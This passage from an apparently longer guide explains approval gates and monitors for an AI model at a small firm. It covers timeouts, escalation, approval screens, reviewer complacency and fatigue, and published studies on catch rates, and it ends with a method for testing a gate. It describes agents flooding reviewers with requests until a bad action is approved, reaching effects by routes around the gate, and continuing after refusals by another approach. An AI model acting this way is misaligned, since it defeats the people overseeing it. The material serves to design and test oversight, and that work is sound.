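If somebody answers in time, consent and veto lead to the same result. They differ when nobody does. Consent then costs the firm as much as blocking would, and a veto costs as much as acting without asking. In the earlier notation, a veto is cheaper in those cases when

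$$pL < (1-p)B.$$

Suppose $p$, the chance that the action is unwanted, is 1%. If moving an appointment at a customer's request is worth $10 and a mistaken move costs $20, the average loss when the person asked for approval doesn't reply is $0.20 under a veto and $9.90 under consent. If deleting an old file is worth $1 and a mistaken deletion costs $5,000, the average loss is $50 under a veto and $0.99 under consent.

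A veto is defensible when the firm can easily reverse the action, waiting would do some harm, and the notice reaches a person who has time to read it. The veto window should run during working hours, because a two-hour window that opens at 2 a.m. closes before anyone is awake, and the assistant then acts without oversight. Consent suits larger payments, promises to customers, and unfamiliar actions for which the firm has no good estimate of $p$.

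For irreversible actions, silence should never count as consent, even if the formula favors a veto. An employee who doesn't respond may agree, but may also be asleep or may never have received the message. An estimate of $p$ from ordinary days could also be far too low when a stranger's email has misled the assistant. And an employee who reads the notice late can still move an appointment back, but can't undo an irreversible deletion.

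### When nobody answers

A request for approval can't stay open indefinitely, because the facts behind it go out of date and the customer is waiting. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends setting a time limit, then escalating to a second reviewer or manager, and finally using a safe fallback, usually blocking the action.

The firm could send each request to the employee on duty and pass it to the owner if the employee hasn't answered within two working hours. If the owner hasn't answered by the end of the next working day, the gate refuses the action. The assistant can then prepare a new intent from current facts. Meanwhile, the harness can send the customer a standard acknowledgment.

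The second approver steps in only when the first hasn't answered. If the first approver refuses, the request ends, because otherwise the assistant could keep asking until someone agreed.

By default, OpenClaw denies a command that needs approval if it can't reach an approval screen. An owner can change this fallback to allow everything, but then the assistant has the most freedom when nobody is there.

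An agent can also repeat an unanswered request. Over a 60-hour weekend, the firm's assistant wakes 120 times, and each run could ask about the same lamp, so the harness has to track pending requests and merge repeats. Kodathala and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of open requests and locking out an agent after repeated refusals. None of the seven mechanisms they could test had any such limit within a run. Limits may not be enough. Even with them, an agent that sent many requests in their simulation got a bad action approved 45% to 60% of the time, though that result depends on how they modeled the human approver.

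Blocking an unapproved action can be riskier than allowing it. Suppose a payment to a supplier is due to go out on Saturday, and on Friday night an email arrives with new bank details for that supplier. If the assistant asks to pause the payment and nobody answers, blocking the pause by default lets the payment go out. The firm can undo a pause on Monday but perhaps not a payment. The owner can permit such pauses in the standing grant.

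### When to ask during a long task

A person who checks only the final result of a task with many steps may find that everything after the second step is wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, examines where to put confirmations within such a task. In a first study with eight people, seven disliked confirming only at the end. When something was wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

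The researchers turned this pattern into a model of expected time. In a simplified version, every step succeeds with probability $q$. Confirming a result takes time $t_c$, inspecting one earlier step takes $t_d$, and redoing a step takes $t_r$. If the user last verified step $i$ and the next confirmation comes after step $j$, the expected remaining time is

$$T[i,j] = t_c + q^{\,j-i}\,T^*[j] + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q^{\,m-i-1}(1-q)\Bigl((m-i)\,t_d + (j-m+1)\,t_r + T^*[m-1]\Bigr).$$

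Here $T^*[j]$ is the shortest expected time from step $j$ onward, which is zero once the user has verified the last step. The second term covers the case where all the steps are right. The sum covers each possible position $m$ of the first error, which determines how many steps the user must inspect and how many the agent must redo. An algorithm works backward from the end of the task to find the best places to ask.

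Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled confirmations and once with a single confirmation at the end. The schedule reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred it.

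The benefit depended on when the error occurred. Scheduled confirmations reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. The first confirmation is therefore the most valuable. If an employee asks the assistant to reschedule 12 appointments, it should show the employee the first one or two before it continues.

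The saving would probably be smaller with a more accurate agent, because there would be fewer errors for checks to catch. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the model's assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step give only about a one in three chance of completing a task without a mistake.

The model also minimizes time rather than harm. It treats every error as one that the agent can fix by redoing the step, which isn't true of a refund or a deleted file. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require confirmation for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. At night, when an answer may take hours, the assistant can do all the private, reversible work first and ask once, just before the first step that affects somebody else.

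### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

An approval can match the agent's action exactly and still let through something the owner has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Only someone who knows what went into the file and the user's original instruction can see the problem.

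Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action about to run, and states the combined effect in one sentence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Each part of that sentence links to the recorded events behind it. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer has to decide whether it is one.

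In a test reported in November 2026, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions on one of four screens. Half of the proposed actions were forbidden.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
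| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The effect of organizing it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced approvals of forbidden actions by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either screen, and one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

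The volunteers saw correct statements, but in real use software has to work them out. The researchers built a monitor that records which files and data each new file came from. If the agent creates a file $z'$ from inputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the monitor assumes that the file may contain something from all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the set of sources recorded for $z$. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares these sources with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

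The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations in scripted tests and raised five false alerts on 120 acceptable actions. It caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% without its memory of those steps. When the researchers used it as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, forbidden effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Both agents used small, older models, so the starting rates are weak evidence about current products.

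When the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking every unknown case reduced the completion rate of harmless runs to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

A cumulative check on money can be a simple sum. The European regulation lets payment providers skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30. The exemption ends when the payments since the last authentication total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which limit the provider applies. The firm's limit of three automatic refunds a day is similar.

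The regulation also allows one approval for a batch of payments, in which case the code must be specific to the total and the payees. The firm could use this method for refunds that pile up over a weekend, but it should calculate the digest from the complete list. If the approval covered only the total and the payees, the assistant could pay one customer $10 too much and another $10 too little, and the approval would still be valid.

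## How well people catch bad actions

Even when an approval request describes an action completely, the person who receives it may approve without reading. Researchers studied this problem in other automated systems long before AI agents existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people who supervise machines or rely on their advice. When other tasks compete for their attention, supervisors can become complacent, checking a system too rarely and so missing its failures. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. People also show automation bias, which means they act on a system's bad advice or overlook a problem it didn't flag. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias.

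Reliable systems make complacency more likely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. The small firm's assistant is reliable, with about 98% of its outward actions acceptable, and the employee who reviews them has other work to do.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

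In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode judged the same commands.

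The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that auto mode had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

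The 6 is lower than it would be if the two observers made their mistakes independently. In that case, the testers would have stopped the same 13.6% of the commands that auto mode allowed:

$$116 \times \frac{143}{1{,}053} \approx 16.$$

If each command counts as a separate case, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The gap probably arises because commands the model classifies as harmless tend to look harmless to people too. If either observer could have stopped a command, the miss rate would have been 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for auto mode alone.

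The testers also stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' later rate was only slightly higher than the roughly 3% of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject, though these are different groups of people. Anthropic also doesn't report choosing the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

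### Approvals in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The high approval rate for prompts fits the experiment's result but is weak evidence for it, because an approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous prompts a reviewer catches. Suppose that 1% of prompts are dangerous and that two reviewers approve everything else. If one catches 13.6% of the dangerous prompts and the other catches 90%, their overall approval rates are 99.9% and 99.1%. The experiment is more informative because it tested people on actions already known to be bad, which is necessary to measure how many they catch.

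Anthropic's comparison of real sessions rated the severity of actions from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. The 6.3% and 2.4% rates of serious harm mentioned earlier are the shares of sessions with an unrequested action that scored 7 or above. Manual approval did worse than auto mode at every level of severity. The comparison covered only flagged sessions, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Some users also don't look at prompts at all, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of 290 incident reports to automatic approval.

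### How far the result applies

Anthropic sells the observer that did best in this comparison, and it published the result in its post announcing auto mode as the default. The test used clearly dangerous commands, which auto mode is built to block. Model observers did much worse on AmPermBench, where the limits of a request were unclear. The testers had little at stake because they weren't protecting their own code or data, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

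People did much better in two experiments described earlier. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, or 68% excluding the call to the airport, which most of them were happy to allow. Reviewers also caught more with the approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested.

| Experiment | Requests per person | Bad requests per person | Bad ones stopped | Acceptable ones stopped |
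|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | more than 50 in some sessions | 1 | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, approving every action | 18 | 7 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 12 | 6 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 12 | 6 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Two differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain sentences that gave the amount or the recipient, while Anthropic's testers had to recognize a dangerous command. Bad requests were also common in the two studies with higher catch rates, so participants had a reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues expect people to fall into routine approval when violations are rare, and they recommend experiments that vary how often violations occur. Without those experiments, it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from rarity and how much from wording.

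How often a reviewer sees a bad action depends partly on the gate. In the firm's 100-day review, 50 of 3,000 outward actions should have been stopped. An employee who had to review every action would see a bad one about once in 60 requests, as in Anthropic's experiment. The firm's observer held 99 actions, of which 40 were bad. An employee who reviews only those 99 sees a mix much like the one in Yan's study, which may make it easier to stay alert.

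That employee can also approve bad actions that the observer stopped. The observer missed 10 of the 50 bad actions and held the other 40. If the employee decides on those 40 and catches 60% of them, another 16 go ahead, for a total of 26. At the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the total is about 45. A person who knows that the observer objected might look harder and catch more than these rates suggest. If the observer's decisions were final, only the original 10 would go ahead, but the firm would lose all 59 acceptable actions that the observer had stopped by mistake. The firm should therefore make the block final for actions that could do serious damage.

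### What developers do with prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". People tend to describe their own habits favorably, so the true shares who skim or approve by default may be higher.

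About 77% of respondents said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test should have triggered this caution, yet the testers approved 86% of them. This may be because people can't react to a deletion unless they read the command closely enough to notice it.

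Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference, which is another argument against software that turns them into a permanent rule. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

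Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't necessarily take the same care when approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

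Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests they still had to approve.

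Developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to approve actions without close review. This held for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey can't show whether reading diffs leads to closer review or whether careful developers are simply more likely to read them.

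Records of real reviews avoid the weaknesses of self-reports. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects didn't rise over those months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

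However, the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. They favor habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but better code also needs fewer comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that experience still predicted approval after accounting for the date and size of each change. The shift is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Around half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

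### When more questions make a gate less safe

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, a gate that sends more requests can let more harm through. Turan shows this with the simulated reviewer described earlier. The reviewer's catch rate $r(\ell)$ at request $\ell$ falls by 2 percentage points with each request beyond a capacity of $C$, to a minimum of 20%.

Suppose there are $n$ dangerous actions and the gate allows $n_0$ of them without asking. If dangerous action $i$ reaches the reviewer as request number $\ell_i$, the expected share that gets through is

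$$D = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(n_0 + \sum_{i \text{ asked}} \bigl(1 - r(\ell_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The safest setting lies between sending few actions for review, which makes $n_0$ large, and sending nearly all of them, which makes the values of $\ell_i$ large. When those values are large, a tired reviewer judges many of the dangerous actions. With a capacity of 50 and 125 actions, $D$ was lowest, at 22%, when the gate sent 90 of the actions (72%) for review. It rose to 39% when the gate sent all of them. The reviewer's catch rate reaches its minimum at the 90th request, so the reviewer judges the other 35 at that minimum rate.

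Turan's result comes from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, in which the catch rate falls from 100% to 20%. Anthropic's testers also got worse with more prompts, but their catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's set counted as dangerous, whereas nearly all requests in an office would be harmless. In this model, asking about a dangerous action can only improve the chance of stopping it, so the main way to save attention is to stop asking about harmless ones.

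Sending people fewer requests doesn't always help, though. In Yan's study, people who answered 10 requests approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% for people who answered 18. Perhaps 18 requests are too few to tire anyone. At the firm, narrow rules settle most of the 30 outward actions a day, so an employee might see only a few requests. Those few are unlikely to tire anyone within a day, and the slow drift over months that Yu and colleagues describe is the bigger concern.

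### Better requests and stronger warnings

The remedy with the best direct evidence is changing the content of the request. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, the best screen cut approvals of forbidden actions by more than half and raised the share of correct answers to questions about the situation from 57% to 82%. But decisions took about twice as long, and the average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27 to 43. At 33 seconds per decision, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, so detailed screens suit a gate that sends reviewers a few requests a day, not one that sends them constantly. Hossain and colleagues say that research is still needed on whether reviewers notice when the screen itself is wrong.

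Showing people everything the agent did is less effective. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser and lists each of its steps. In one task, participants used it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could see every step and take over at any time, but 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the lists long and repetitive.

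The researchers then built a display organized around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, it helped people find errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but had no meaningful effect on how often they correctly judged whether the agent's answer was right. People who missed an error on the new display were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one on the old display. The test had only 12 participants, so these estimates are rough. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A request that describes how carefully the assistant worked could therefore make an employee less likely to check the result.

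Warnings have mixed effects. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with help from an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. They then asked the participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

| Warning | Noticed or suspected a problem |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
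| A reminder with every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Even with the interrupting alert, only 17.2% could say what had gone wrong. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others under all three warnings. These figures measure whether people noticed a problem, not whether they refused an action. Li and colleagues don't report how often people became suspicious of an agent that was working properly. They also give two different sets of group sizes, which makes the comparison between warnings less certain.

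The alert helped most when people could check the output quickly. In a web search task, 50% of people who saw the alert noticed a problem, compared with 9.8% of those who saw the notice. In an email task, the shares were 15% and 9.3%. Many people who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the problem said they trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-designed system. A warning on the firm's approval page should therefore point to a specific fact that the employee can check, such as "The records show an earlier refund for this order".

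### Training, breaks and planted tests

Telling people to be careful probably won't achieve much. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, awareness of incidents wasn't associated with closer review. Li and colleagues propose practice with simulated attacks instead. In the groups with reminders or alerts, over 90% of participants who had noticed a problem said they would be more cautious in future. This is weak evidence that practice would help everyone else, because these participants had already done better than most and were only stating an intention.

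Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect further remedies from research on automation. They argue that supervising an agent gradually weakens the skills and attention that supervision requires, and that no single remedy is enough. They didn't test the remedies on people who approve agents' actions.

Breaks might remedy a decline within a session, like that of Anthropic's testers, but the experiment didn't test whether a break restores the catch rate. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's work, and rechecking long runs of approvals. The value of rechecking depends on what share of requests is acceptable. If 97% are acceptable, even a perfect reviewer has a 74% chance of approving any ten in a row. If 60% are acceptable, as in the firm's held actions, the chance is only 0.6%, so a run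 of ten approvals is a strong sign that the employee has stopped reading.

A firm can also plant known bad requests and record whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this method. It shows that planting requests can measure a catch rate, but not that it makes people more alert. Planted requests must have no effect even if approved. A small firm would also learn slowly. With one planted request every two weeks, an employee who caught 13 of the 26 in a year could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that an employer could use the results to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

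Another measure has reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. For the cracked lamp, the employee would read the complaint and the order and write down an amount before seeing that the assistant proposed $40. This prevents the assistant's figure from influencing the employee's, but the employee has to do most of the work that the assistant was meant to save. Mitchell and colleagues note that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI in this way. The measure makes more sense for a rare, large payment than for a $40 refund.

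Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the reviewer not benefit from the approval. That is difficult in a small firm, because every complaint the assistant settles is one less for employees to handle. The owner can at least avoid rewarding employees for clearing the queue quickly, and can personally decide on the largest payments.

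## Testing a gate before relying on it

Before the small firm's assistant acts overnight, the owner has to find out whether its access rights, gate, rules and observers work together. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends testing such controls with both people and AI systems before using them. This voluntary guidance comes from the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, which write "super intelligence" where most others write "AI". During the firm's test, an employee keeps approving every outward action, so that none goes ahead on an untested observer's approval alone.

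### Finding every route to an effect

The test starts from effects, because a list of tools leaves out any route that doesn't use a tool. At the firm, the effects are an email going out, money moving, an appointment changing, a file disappearing and somebody's access changing. For each effect, the owner writes down every way the assistant might cause it.

The owner then tries each route with a harmless action, such as an email to the firm's own test address, once with the gate set to refuse everything and once with it set to allow everything. The second trial is necessary because an email can fail to arrive for reasons that have nothing to do with the gate, such as a mistyped address. For email, the results should look like this:

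| Route | Gate refuses everything | Gate allows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Email tool | Gate logs a refusal | Email arrives |
| Moving an appointment, which notifies the customer | Gate logs a refusal | Notice arrives |
| Script that contacts the mail server | Sandbox blocks it | Sandbox blocks it |
| Drafting sub-agent | No right to send | No right to send |
| Job that the assistant schedules for later | No right to schedule | No right to schedule |

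If an email arrives while the gate is refusing everything, the AI system sent it by a route that bypasses the gate, and the owner has to close that route before testing anything else.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The owner should therefore test what the assistant could do, not only what it has done. An AI system can help search for ways around the gate, but the agencies advise using one only where its out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. For the firm, that means running the search on a copy of the setup with test accounts and no real customers.

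### Building a labelled set

Next, the owner needs a set of actions with known correct answers. The best source is the firm's own log, since published tests mostly cover code and servers. Each entry should contain the action, what triggered the run, the facts the observer would have, the label, and the rule that justifies the label:

| Proposed action | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 to the card that paid for the order | Acceptable | Refund up to $50, only to the card used for the purchase |
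| Refund $40 to a card named in the email | Should be stopped | The same |
| Confirm an appointment that is in the calendar | Acceptable | Confirm only appointments already in the calendar |
| Confirm an appointment that a customer has only asked for | Should be stopped | The same |

Writing down the rule shows which labels depend on information the observer was never given. This was true of most of the out-of-scope actions in the study by Yang and colleagues. They wrote eight statements of scope before looking at any results, and confirmed that these reproduced the benchmark's label for all 389 combinations of request and target in their data. The firm can make a similar check by giving a colleague the rule and the facts but not the label. If the colleague assigns a different label, the owner should fix both the rule and the standing grant before testing the observer.

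The earlier 100-day review supplies 50 bad actions. The owner can construct more by changing one fact in an acceptable action, as in the table. Constructed actions may be easier or harder to judge than real ones, so the owner should score the two groups separately. The owner should also set aside part of the collection until the end. Once someone adjusts the rules to correct errors on certain actions, those actions no longer show how the observer handles new ones.

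### Running the observer without enforcement

The observer now judges actions but cannot affect them. In a replay, the method Yang and colleagues used, software sends the observer recorded actions without executing them. In a live trial, the observer records a verdict on each new action, and an employee decides whether to allow the action without seeing that verdict. Both tests must give the observer exactly the input it will have in normal use.

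The owner compares the verdicts with the labels and counts misses, false blocks and missing verdicts separately. The replay should run several times, since an observer can give different verdicts on the same action. The record should also state how the firm chose the labels, what scope the instructions contained and what the observer could read about each target. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting these details with any miss rate, because changing them can greatly change the result.

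If the assistant takes no out-of-scope actions during the live trial, the trial can't show how often the gate would miss them. When Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with the scope stated, there were no out-of-scope actions, so they could not calculate a miss rate. A month-long live trial at the firm could end the same way, leaving the replay as the only evidence about misses.

Neither method shows what the assistant does after a refusal. In the same reruns, the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex, but only from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often tried to write to its memory files, was refused, and left the task unfinished. The firm should therefore finish by running the assistant on test accounts with the gate enforcing its verdicts, and check whether the work gets done.

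### What the scores mean over a year

The assistant takes about 30 outward actions a day, or 11,000 a year. In the 100-day review, 1.7% of them should have been stopped. Suppose that clearer instructions have since reduced this to 0.1%, or 11 a year, and that the observer has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-block rate from Anthropic's launch tests. An average year would look like this:

| | Let through | Stopped | Total |
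|---|---|---|---|
| Should be stopped | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Acceptable | 10,945 | 44 | 10,989 |
| Total | 10,947 | 53 | 11,000 |

Only 9 of the 53 stops are justified, or about one in six. In general, if $b$ is the share of actions that are bad, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-block rate, the justified share of stops is

$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}.$$

With the same observer and the earlier 1.7%, 78% of stops would be justified. As the assistant behaves better, a larger share of the stops are mistakes, even though the observer is no worse. An owner who judged the observer by its pointless interruptions might therefore turn it off. At about one stop a week, an employee has time to look at each one properly.

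Whether two misses a year are acceptable depends on how much each one costs. The expected loss is about $94 a year if each miss costs $50, and about $9,350 if each costs $5,000. The owner should set a separate pass mark for each kind of action and leave the kinds with the most expensive misses to fixed rules. Demanding zero misses from a model observer may be impractical. In Turan's test on 125 mostly difficult coding actions, a model-scored gate reached zero misses only by sending almost every safe action to a person.

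The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of bad proposals. If the observer missed 17% of them and its errors were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would get through is about 84% ($1 - 0.83^{10}$). But errors can also cluster. If the observer always misses refunds to the wrong card and catches everything else, ten such refunds would all get through. This pattern may not be visible in an overall miss rate of 17%, so the owner should also list the misses by kind of action.

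### How many trials are enough

A test with no misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of catching all of $n$ independent bad actions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good for large $n$ and somewhat too high for small $n$. If the observer caught all 11 bad actions in a year, the exact upper bound on its miss rate would still be 24%. An observer with a 17% miss rate has a 13% chance of catching all 11.

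To show that the miss rate is probably below 5%, the firm needs to test the gate on about 60 bad actions without a miss. Ordinary work would take more than five years to supply that many, so the owner has to use old and constructed ones. With a single miss among the 60, the firm could show only that the rate is probably below about 8%. To show that it is probably below 1%, the firm would need 300 bad actions and no misses.

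The false-block rate is much easier to measure because acceptable actions are common. It takes about 25 days to collect 750 of them, and if the gate wrongly blocks none, the upper bound on the rate is 0.4%.

These figures are valid only if the trials differ from one another. Sixty rewordings of one refund request test little more than one judgment, and replaying 60 actions three times doesn't give 180 separate trials. The statistics also apply only to the model's judgment, not to fixed rules.

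### When the people labelling disagree

An observer's score can't be more certain than the labels behind it. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among all three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa. The majority's label matched Turan's own 74% of the time.

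An observer that reproduced the majority's view perfectly would therefore score only 74% against Turan's labels. The simulated reviewers are a rough substitute for people, and human reviewers might agree more or less. But much of the disagreement came from different tolerance for risk, which can also vary among employees of a small firm.

Labelling errors distort the measured miss rate most when bad actions are rare. Suppose that 1 of 1,000 actions is bad, and an employee labels it correctly but also marks 0.5% of the acceptable actions as bad. The set then contains about 6 actions labelled bad, but only one of them is bad. A perfect observer would stop that one, allow the other five, and get a miss rate of 83%. Somebody should therefore recheck every action labelled bad before anyone calculates a score.

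Two people should label the set separately. Where they disagree, they should first check whether the written rule settles the case. If it doesn't, the owner decides and rewrites the rule. A majority vote would produce a label but leave the observer without a rule to apply. If some cases remain in dispute, the firm can report two scores, one with those cases and one without. For example, suppose the set has 60 bad actions, 10 of them with disputed labels, and the observer misses 6, including 4 of the disputed ones. Its miss rate is 10% (6 of 60) with the disputed actions and 4% (2 of 50) without them.

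### Rehearsing failures

Tests on recorded actions don't measure what happens when part of the gate stops working. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend running drills and having ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. The firm should use test accounts to rehearse at least three failures.

**A missing approver.** On a Friday evening, the assistant requests approval for a test refund and nobody answers. The refund must not run, and the escalation, the time limit and the merging of repeated requests should all work as planned. The employee should also try to approve the request after it expires, to check that the gate rejects the late approval.

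To test how the gate handles a failed observer, the owner shuts the observer down, then makes it reply too late, then makes it return something that isn't a verdict. Each time, the gate should refuse the action and log that it had no verdict. The program that enforces the verdicts needs a separate test. If that program crashes, the assistant must have no other way to reach the payment service, and restarting the program must not release old requests.

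To test a stop order during a task, an employee orders a stop after the assistant has issued a refund but before it has emailed the customer. No further tool call should run, including calls from sub-agents and scripts, and the next heartbeat shouldn't restart the work. The test should record how many actions took effect after the order and how long after the order the last one took effect.

Amazon Web Services (2026) warns that killing an agent can corrupt the state of systems that depend on its work, and that customers often improvise containment during an incident. The rehearsal should therefore continue after the agent is halted, until an employee has used the log, rather than the assistant's memory, to find the unfinished task and write to the customer. If the employee can't tell whether the refund went through, the firm isn't ready to stop the assistant safely.

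### Repeating the test

A test result applies only to the combination of model, tools, rules and harness that was tested. A new tool can open a new route, so the owner has to repeat the route trials and label some actions that use the tool. If the assistant or the observer gets a new model, the owner should repeat the replay and the trial with enforcement. A changed rule can make old labels wrong. After a change to the harness, the owner should repeat everything, including the rehearsals. Vendors often update hosted products, so a short replay every month is sensible even if the firm has changed nothing.

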